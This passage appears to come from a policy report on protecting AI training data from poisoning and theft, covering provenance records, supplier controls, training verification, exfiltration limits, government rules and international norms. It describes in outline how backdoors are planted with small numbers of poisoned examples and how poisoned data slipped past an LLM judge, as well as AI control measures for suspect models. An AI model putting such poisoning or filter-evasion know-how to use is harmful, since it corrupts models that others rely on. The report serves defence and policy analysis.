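Suppose a developer lists two files on Monday, a repair manual from a supplier and a web page that an attacker poisoned the week before. On Wednesday an intruder changes a paragraph in the manual. On Friday, just before training, a program recalculates both hashes.

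| File | When somebody poisoned it | Friday's hash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair manual | After listing | Differs from Monday's | The program stops the training run |
| Web page | Before listing | Matches Monday's | The model trains on the poison |

A poisoned web page will pass a hash check if the developer calculated the original hash from the poisoned version. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), New Zealand's edition of a guide that security agencies from eight countries issued in March, acknowledges this limit. The agencies expect more from provenance records that cover a dataset's whole history, but such methods are still in development.

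A complete provenance record could give a page's address, the time the crawler copied it and every filter it passed, but the page could still be false. The record would be most useful later, when the developer learned that a website was hostile and needed to find everything that came from it. Hershkovitz recommends that organisations assume some poisoning will happen, know how much confidence each source deserves, and plan for what to do when that confidence proves misplaced.

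### From the source to the training run

Each stage of the data's life needs its own controls, because the people who could corrupt it differ.

| Stage | Threat | Main control | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Hostile publishers | Prefer publishers with a known record | Reputable sites that repeat a falsehood |
| Collecting | Swapped or briefly altered pages | Hashes, addresses and dates for every item | Pages poisoned before the first copy |
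| Buying | Poison or leaks at a supplier | Contract terms, quarantine and testing | Poison that looks like good work |
| Storing | Intruders who alter files | Write-once storage and signed manifests | Insiders who can sign changes |
| Labelling | Dishonest contractors | A record of each item's author, and a limit per person | Several contractors acting together |
| Mixing | Extra files or weakened filters | Two-person approval | Two colluding employees |
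| Training | Last-minute substitutions | A hash check before the run | Poison already in the manifest |
| Keeping old data | Later theft | Secure deletion | Copies made earlier |

The most detailed official advice on the early stages is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which three American agencies wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. For datasets that consist of web addresses, it recommends that compilers publish a hash of each item and that users discard any download that does not match. It also advises compilers to revisit the addresses periodically and check anything that has changed. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying articles in random order, or holding recent edits for review before releasing a copy, so that an attacker cannot time a malicious edit to be included in the copy.

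Web crawls are harder to protect, because nobody has approved an original version of each page. The agencies suggest looking for consensus, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This would defeat somebody who controls one site, but a developer who simply counted sites might treat propaganda from the Pravda network, which has hundreds of sites, as well confirmed. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet a crawl properly not to use one until better ways of establishing trust exist.

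Later evidence casts doubt on another of their suggestions, which was to add clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean text does little to stop a simple backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues found that it can even strengthen a hidden effect.

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend that developers check a data supplier's security before signing a contract, write security requirements into it, and require the supplier to report incidents. The developer should hold incoming data on isolated machines and test it before moving it to internal systems. The agencies also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls its version of these checks "Know Your Supplier", and argues that governments should apply the same care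 to data for fields such as transport safety and drug discovery as well as data for chatbots.

Testing data in quarantine should catch malicious programs and crude poisoning, but it is a poor substitute for knowing who wrote the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model acting as judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to provide a record of everyone who handled the data, but say researchers still need to work out how suppliers could prove that the record is accurate.

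A record of authorship would also let a developer limit how many answers it accepts from each contractor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, 90 poisoned example answers were enough to plant a backdoor. If the limit were 20 answers per person on a subject, an attacker would need at least five contractors. The limit would be useless if one person could open five accounts, so the supplier would have to check identities. When employees revise data after delivery, the NSA and its partners want whoever makes a change to sign it.

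Users also supply training data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could coax a chatbot into slanted answers and then give those answers "thumbs up" ratings, hoping the developer will train on the ratings. Developers could limit how much any one account, or group of related accounts, contributes to the ratings they train on.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that once the data is inside the company, developers keep it in storage where files cannot be changed after they are written, with copies in several places and regular hash checks. More than one person would have to approve any new version. Staff would log every filter and alteration, and label synthetic text with the model that produced it. The label would help them find text from an earlier version of the same model, which is the most likely to pass on hidden traits.

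The filters also need protection. An intruder who cannot alter the data might replace a filter with a weaker one, or corrupt the examples used to train it to recognise poison. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filter still catches them. The developer would have to tag those samples and remove any the filter missed, or the test would contaminate the model.

Developers should do the last hash check when the training program opens the data. If it fails, the NSA and its partners want the developer to abort the run and audit the whole database. The model's parameters change at every step of training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with, but developers can sign the copies they save, which makes it harder to swap in a poisoned model. Signatures would also help anyone who builds on another organisation's partly trained model, a route for poisoning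 that Minnich and colleagues describe.

### Proving what a model learned from

A signed manifest identifies a set of files, but it does not prove that a particular model was trained on those files and nothing else. A defence ministry buying a model might want such proof, since an insider could have added a few hundred unlisted documents.

A 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, outlines one way to check whether large training runs follow rules. The developer saves copies of the model at different points in training and records the data used between them. An inspector starts from one copy, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

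Full records would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne's list of what to record at each training step includes the parameters before and after, the random numbers used, and the exact batch of data. One copy of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would fill 200,000 terabytes. Saving a copy every thousand steps would reduce that to 200 terabytes, but rerunning the training between saved copies would then take longer.

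Repeating the work is also expensive. If an inspector divided the run into 100 equal stretches and repeated five at random, the check would cost about 5 per cent as much as the original training. If somebody had tampered with only one stretch, the check would have just a 5 per cent chance of including it. Repeating the whole run would double the cost of training.

Even an honest repeat of a training run rarely gives identical parameters, because thousands of chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector therefore has to allow for small discrepancies, which could hide the effect of a few extra documents. Training methods that give the same result every time would solve this, but Banerjee and Aarne say these methods need more research.

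Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a check that needs less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, but the advantage fades. An inspector can therefore test a saved copy on the data the developer claims to have just used, without repeating any training. If the copy predicts that text no better than unfamiliar text, the developer probably did not use it. This works better for confirming that listed data was present than for finding unlisted data, since an inspector cannot test text they have never seen.

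None of these methods would catch the poisoned web page from the earlier example, because the developer listed it and did train on it. They also require the inspector to see the data and the saved models, which commercial developers guard closely. They might show that one model was not trained on a stolen dataset, but they could not show that the developer had never trained another model on it.

### Keeping data from being copied

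Hashes and signatures don't protect against theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. Protection depends on limiting who can open the files and how much data they can take.

Limits on outgoing traffic work best for very large files. If a developer allowed no more than 10 gigabytes a day to leave its training systems, a thief would need 100 days to remove a one-terabyte model and more than six years to remove Olmo 3's pretraining data. Post-training data the size of Olmo 3's would take 18 days, and 3 gigabytes of practice tasks would take about seven hours. Such a limit therefore gives the least protection to the data most worth stealing. Linwei Ding took some 2,000 pages of Google's documents, which would not have come close to the limit.

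Small, valuable datasets need stricter access controls. The developer could keep practice tasks, marking guides and users' conversations in separate systems, so that one stolen login does not open them all. Two people would have to approve any export, and staff who need the data for training runs could use it without being able to download it. Encryption protects a lost drive or an intercepted transfer, but not files that an authorised employee opens on screen. Logs of who opened which files would at least help investigators, if someone reviews them before the employee leaves.

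Security controls should apply to staff at every level. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security rules or present unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers may handle the data directly with little supervision. Vetting is useful for both groups, but it mostly catches problems that exist at hiring, and a foreign intelligence service may approach an employee years later.

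The NSA and its partners recommend wiping drives securely before reusing or discarding them, because thieves could steal the old data. But a developer that deletes its training data cannot search it if someone later finds a backdoor. Keeping the hashes helps only a little, since a hash can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine but cannot be used to reconstruct the file. For expensive or sensitive data, an encrypted archive disconnected from the network is probably the better compromise.

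Suppliers would need the same controls, since a developer's own security doesn't protect tasks stored on somebody else's server. After the Mercor breach, several competing developers had to worry about their data at the same time. A supplier could limit such damage by keeping each customer's data in a separate system with its own encryption key. It could also divide projects so that each contractor sees only a small part, although contractors who understand the whole task may write better answers.

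The security a developer needs depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne use levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency might involve about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million. A top-priority one could involve 1,000 people for several years and close to $1 billion. Banerjee and Aarne think that defences against either need more research before developers can rely on them, and that stopping the larger operation involves unsolved problems. Ordinary good security practice should defeat many criminals and disgruntled employees, but it is unlikely to stop a determined major power.

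### What standards and companies promise

The agencies wrote the 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. They call filtering web-scale data for large models a "best-effort endeavor" and admit that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. But they ask developers to describe their filters and supply evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

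Official guidance can also overstate the threat. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite the 2025 guidance as confirmation that hostile actors have begun to poison training data. That guidance explains how poisoning works and draws on experiments by Carlini and colleagues, but it identifies no actual attack.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone furthest in writing standards for developers themselves. In 2024, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues adapted NIST's existing advice on secure software in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (*NIST SP 800-218A*). The document calls for protecting training data as carefully as code, and adds a new practice of confirming the data's integrity before use.

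More specific controls are taking longer. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) set out a plan to adapt the institute's general security catalogue to AI, with one volume for developers. NIST intended to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developers' volume as a link between the catalogue and the 2024 practices. But the project's renamed page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed that volume as a proposal on 20 October 2026. The newest document on the page was a January outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications.

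NIST is also preparing broader advice on AI and cybersecurity. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. According to National Law Review, the draft extends the checks that companies make on their suppliers to the provenance and integrity of data.

Leading developers' published commitments have focused on the theft of finished models. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the model's parameters and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tied its security levels to the theft of parameters. Similar measures could protect training data, but a commitment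 to protect parameters does not require a company to protect its training data in the same way.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain little information about provenance. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 listed broad categories of data: public web pages, material from third parties and paid contractors, conversations from consenting users, and text generated by Anthropic. It included no manifest that a customer could check. Anthropic may keep excellent internal records, but outsiders can verify far more about Olmo 3 because its developers released the training data.

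### Cost, secrecy and suspicion

At a gigabyte a second, one computer could hash Olmo 3's pretraining data in under seven hours. Staff time is the larger burden, because engineers constantly adjust filters and mixtures, and each change might have to wait for a colleague's approval. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their proposals would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption. A developer could reduce the burden by letting routine changes through automatically and requiring two-person approval only for new sources, changes to filters and the final mixture.

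Banerjee and Aarne would keep filters confidential and divide knowledge of them among separate teams, so that no single insider could teach an attacker to evade them all. They acknowledge that this secrecy may produce worse filters and leave a few people with unusual power over the whole process. Openness can also help defenders. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could find a trap page in FineWeb because anyone can search that dataset, but outsiders can't search a closed developer's data. Publishing test results without the filters' code, as the NSA and its partners suggest, would give customers some evidence while revealing less to attackers.

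Strict rules could be hardest on the people who give data away. The agencies want those who compile datasets to certify, to the best of their ability, that they contain nothing malicious or inaccurate. Common Crawl cannot check billions of pages for accuracy, and neither could a much richer organisation. If customers insisted on such certificates, universities and small companies might lose the open datasets they depend on, while large developers continued to use their own crawls. It would be fairer to expect compilers to publish hashes and a record of how they processed the data, since they can do both.

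Insider controls can also turn into suspicion of anyone with ties to China. Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services, which may also put pressure on people through relatives in China. But the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018, shows the risk of focusing on one country. Several cases against academics collapsed, and in 2022 the department ended the programme, accepting that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

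Excluding Chinese researchers would deprive American developers of much of their talent and would not stop an employee of another nationality from selling a login. Conduct is a better guide because it can give a far more specific warning than nationality, as it did when Ding was setting up an AI company in China while working for Google. Export limits and two-person approval apply to everyone, so a company can use them without deciding whom to distrust.

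## What would governments have to do?

Governments would have to use powers that companies lack. They can use secret intelligence to warn developers, restrict sales to rivals, impose legal duties, set conditions in their own contracts, and pay for tests that no company would run alone. By late 2026 the United States, the European Union and China had each done some of this. But most of their rules protect personal information or control what chatbots tell the public, and few deal directly with foreign states that poison training data.

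### Warning developers

An intelligence agency that knew which websites or accounts a rival was using to plant poisoned data could give developers a short list, so they wouldn't have to search all their data for unfamiliar poison. But sharing the list might reveal how the agency got it, and the agency might prefer to keep watching the rival.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to serve critical industries that use AI. Banks and other industries already use such centres to exchange warnings about attacks. Banerjee and Aarne want the AI-ISAC to also include the companies that build AI, and to cover poisoning as well as ordinary hacking. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date for the centre, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development,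 CISA official says* (2026).

The US government has since concentrated on a different problem. *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws that AI has found. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating such work, were overblown, though they said it could help organisations decide what to fix first. In October President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical industries. CISA has had no visible part in it, and experts said this could hamper the agency's work with those industries (Geller, 2026, *As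 the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026) notes that the 2015 law protecting companies that share warnings about hacking was close to expiring. Poisoned web pages are neither software flaws nor AI-powered attacks, so a developer that found some would still have no obvious place to report them.

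Specialists also disagree about whether competition law discourages sharing. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacle a myth, because American agencies have accepted legitimate sharing of security information for over two decades. It argues that government clearinghouses fail because their warnings come too late, and that a new one would mainly extend state control over AI. Banerjee and Aarne think existing protections may not cover information about poisoning, and want the government to say explicitly that they do. Their concern is reasonable, since a poisoned practice task, unlike a hacker's internet address, can reveal what a developer is training its model to do. A narrow exemption for this information would do little harm.

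No public case shows that a shared warning has stopped a poisoning attempt. CISA (2025) published voluntary procedures for sharing information about attacks on AI systems, which it developed through [two] exercises simulating such attacks, according to ExecutiveGov. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making CISA responsible for helping to protect the whole AI industry. That would give developers access to more federal services but not, by itself, intelligence about poisoning.

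### Restricting sales and transfers

Since 8 April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted sales of Americans' personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies based in those countries, companies they control, and most people who live there. It applies once an American company has supplied the same foreign buyer with enough data within 12 months to pass a threshold set in *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (eCFR, 2025).

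| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health records | More than 10,000 people |
| Financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as names with social security numbers | More than 100,000 people |

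No threshold applies to precise locations around listed government sites, or to sensitive personal data that a seller markets as belonging to government staff. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it. The rule bans sales and licences outright, but it allows a Chinese company to store or process most of this data, or to invest in an American company that holds it, if the American side follows CISA's security requirements. When an American company sells the data to a buyer in a third country, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries, and the company must report any suspected breach of that term within 14 days.

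The rule covers some data that people buy to train AI, but not the kind that leading developers want most.

| What an American company sells to a Chinese developer | Result |
|---|---|
| Location records from 5,000 cars, to train self-driving software | Banned |
| Health records of 20,000 patients, with names removed | Banned |
| Access to a chatbot that the seller knows can reproduce such records | Banned |
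| Filtered text from public web pages | Allowed |
| Practice tasks and marking guides written by experts | Allowed |

The last two are allowed because the rule excludes widely available public data and any data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. Suppose a Chinese investor takes a board seat at a supplier like Mercor. If the supplier holds the bank details of more than 10,000 American contractors, the rule requires it to protect those details from the investor, but not the tasks the contractors wrote.

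Enforcement appears to have been light, although deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison under the emergency-powers law behind the rule. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page lists guidance and compliance deadlines but no penalties. A proposed private class action accuses Google of breaking the rule by sharing users' information with the Chinese shopping company Temu, according to Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says*. The allegation concerns advertising data rather than AI training.

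Congress or the Commerce Department could extend export controls to practice tasks and simulated workplaces. SemiAnalysis claims that such material from an American supplier greatly helped two Chinese developers, which suggests that controls would have some effect. Suppliers might lose little existing business if, as People's Daily said, China provides only about 2 per cent of one supplier's revenue. But suppliers planning to expand in Asia would object, and Chinese developers would have more reason to steal the material or copy American models' answers.

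On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

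The draft reportedly focuses on technologies such as models, agents and computing clusters, not on datasets. China already controls data exports under other laws. A company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", which includes data whose theft or alteration could directly endanger national security. It also needs one to export, within a year, ordinary personal information about more than a million people or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Unlike the American rule, the "important data" category can cover industrial or mapping data that is not about any individual.

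### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning as a threat that developers of some AI systems must guard against. Article 15 requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to it, and Article 10 requires developers to examine where their data came from and whether it suits its purpose. Both articles apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but negotiators agreed in May to postpone them.

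| Duty | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Test the model against attack and secure it | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Same dates |
| Check data sources and defend against poisoning | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

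The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Developers must publish summaries that name the main datasets they used and list the largest websites they crawled. The list might show that a developer had copied a large propaganda site, but not that it had collected 250 poisoned pages from small ones. Developers of the most powerful models can also sign a voluntary code, under which they agree to check training data for signs of tampering. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect a military drone's recognition software.

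China's rules for public chatbots are more detailed about the data itself. Since 2023 developers have had to use lawful sources and improve the accuracy of their training data. National standards that took effect in November 2025 cover training data and the people who label it. They build on a 2024 technical document under which developers must reject a source if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or harmful. Developers must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass.

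Those checks would catch a source full of banned political content but would almost never catch a small backdoor. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a sample of 4,000 would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing any of them. The 2024 document's labelling rules are more useful, because they forbid one person from both labelling and reviewing data in the same task, so a dishonest contractor could not approve their own work.

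The United States has mostly relied on voluntary standards, many of them unfinished. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a general description of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed any of it. Like the European summaries, these descriptions help outsiders understand what a model learned from but do not show whether anyone tampered with the data.

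Stricter duties would probably help most if they required developers to keep signed records and report confirmed poisoning, neither of which depends on detecting every attack. Large developers could afford this fairly easily, but the cost might make a small company or university give up training models. A government could therefore exempt models below a certain size. The Internet Governance Project's objection to state control also applies more strongly to legal duties than to voluntary sharing.

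### Conditions on what governments buy

A government can demand more from its suppliers than it could easily require of a whole industry. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. Section 1513 lists data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, alongside insider threats, tampering and theft. The Pentagon had to report on its progress by June 2026. A supplier has to meet the requirements only once they appear in its contract.

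The same law requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and certain other Chinese companies from its systems. This is a sensible precaution against direct foreign control, but it does little to control where an American model's training data comes from. An American developer could train on text generated by a Chinese model, as the K2 team did. A buyer therefore needs to know which models produced a supplier's synthetic data, as well as where the supplier is based.

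Separately, civilian agencies have to worry that a supplier might train on confidential government files. In guidance from April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to forbid this in contracts unless they had explicitly consented. A supplier bound by such a clause holds less government data, which makes it a less attractive target for foreign spies.

Banerjee and Aarne favour procurement because it rewards good security without forcing it on everyone. They propose three security levels. An agency could require the lowest, which is meant to stop criminals, for office software and a higher one for targeting systems. But no supplier can yet meet the highest level, so an agency that insisted on it might have nothing to buy. Demanding records is more practical. The Pentagon could require a signed list of training files, prompt notice of any breach, and the right to have inspectors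 examine old versions of the model.

### Exercises, experiments and audits

Banerjee and Aarne propose that American intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies while private specialists try to poison the companies' models. They split the work because few teams are good at both. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. In the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

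The precedent cited for such an exercise is Eligible Receiver 97, in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American military networks and infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command. This is good evidence that an exercise can expose ordinary security failures and persuade officials to act. It is weaker evidence that one would do the same for poisoning, because a team can tell at once whether it has broken into a network but may wait months to learn whether its poisoned data has affected a model.

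Attacking a real training run could waste millions of dollars, so the specialists would work on separate copies of the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne admit that this makes the exercise less realistic and that they do not know how to test poisoning of pretraining data properly. Companies, especially those with customers abroad, might object to letting government hackers study their systems. Keeping the results secret would avoid teaching attackers, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a company had fixed its problems.

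A government could fund the missing research more cheaply than such exercises. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 245 times as much computation as Hu and colleagues' largest model, or roughly 420,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $1.3 million. Adding a clean model for comparison would bring the total to about $2.5 million, before salaries and failed attempts. The experiment would fall short of frontier scale, but it would show whether Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor keeps getting stronger in a model more than 17 times larger.

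The United States already has a group that could help. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, which brings together experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies, among others, to test AI models for national security risks. Banerjee and Aarne also want the government's advanced research agencies to hire three programme managers, one each for detecting corrupted models, securing AI infrastructure, and controlling models that nobody fully trusts.

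A single audit of Common Crawl would help many developers. DFRLab argues that checking such archives would let developers remove harmful material before training, and that smaller companies need this most because they rely on public data and filter it less strictly. If the average page has 1,000 tokens, one edition of 2.2 billion pages contains 2.2 trillion tokens. A small language model that costs 5 cents per million tokens could read them all for about $110,000.

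An audit would be better at finding known campaigns than new ones. An auditor could use a list of Pravda addresses to find that network's pages, but would have to compare texts to find copies on other sites, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state news. An audit would have little chance of finding a backdoor that nobody had described.

Americans would also argue over who decides what counts as propaganda. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign disinformation, closed in December 2024 after Republicans accused it of helping to censor Americans. A government audit of web text would face the same accusation. Universities or non-profits could instead publish labels, such as "copied from a Russian state outlet", and leave developers to decide what to remove. Attackers could read the labels and change their methods, but the labels would still expose material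 they had already published.

### When a model may be poisoned

Agencies also need a plan for the time between suspecting that a model has been poisoned and proving it, which could be months. The INSS memorandum by Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which analysts work with AI output that is plausible but unreliable. These would test whether analysts notice a problem, whom they tell, and whether they can still do their jobs. The exercises cost little compared with training a new model, because the organisers can alter a few answers by hand.

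Shutting down a suspect model may be impractical. The American corps that relies on Maven, for example, could not find nearly 2,000 extra people for its targeting work overnight. Banerjee and Aarne describe intermediate steps from a field called AI control, which aims to get useful work from a model without trusting it. An agency can limit the model to narrow tasks, run it in a sealed-off system, log everything it does, and require a second model to agree before it takes any important action.

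Checking one model against another helps only if the same poison has not affected both. Two American models may share web pages, synthetic text and suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A model from before the suspected poisoning would be a better check, if the agency had kept one that was still good enough for the task. Each step also slows the work, and commanders who bought AI for its speed would object.

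The plan should not make it too easy for a rival to disable a system with a rumour. If an army would switch off its software because of an anonymous claim about a hidden trigger, a rival would not need to poison anything. An agency could restrict the model's most dangerous functions first and wait for test results before deciding whether to withdraw the rest.

### Could states agree to leave civilian training data alone?

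States are unlikely to promise not to copy one another's training data, since most regard peacetime spying as lawful. They are more likely to promise not to corrupt civilian data, because they share so much of it that poison aimed at one country could easily harm another.

Banking offers a close parallel. In *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data* (2017), Maurer, Levite and Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that states promise not to tamper with financial institutions' data or algorithms, reasoning that even hostile governments depend on the same financial system. Governments have not made this a binding agreement. UN members have endorsed voluntary rules against damaging one another's critical infrastructure, but these do not mention training data.

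Negotiators would struggle to agree on what to ban. China's security ministry uses "poisoning" to describe false and politically unwelcome text as well as sabotage, and the United States would not accept an agreement that treated critical news reports as an attack. A workable agreement would have to be narrow. States could promise not to plant hidden triggers in public data, alter files in civilian developers' systems, or tamper with widely shared datasets and models. Even then, they would disagree about datasets that train both civilian and military systems.

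Verification would be much harder than counting missiles, because no state will let foreign inspectors examine its intelligence services. Inspectors could instead examine the alleged damage. They would need dated copies of major public datasets, with digital fingerprints held in several countries, to show whether someone had changed a file. The victim would also have to hand over the suspected data so that an independent laboratory could test whether it caused the damage. This evidence might prove that someone had poisoned the data, but linking the act to a government would still require intelligence that whoever holds it might refuse to share.

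It would be hard to tell whether a state was keeping a promise not to poison training data. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese hacking of Western companies had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. Outsiders could not tell how much the promise had changed China's behaviour, even though hacking leaves more evidence than poisoned web pages do.

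The two countries could still cooperate on removing poisoned data without agreeing on who was responsible. If an American laboratory found a hidden trigger in a dataset that both countries use, it could send the names of the affected files to a Chinese laboratory, which could do the same when it found one. Each would reveal something about its detection methods, but both would get cleaner data, and each could check the other's warnings by examining the files.
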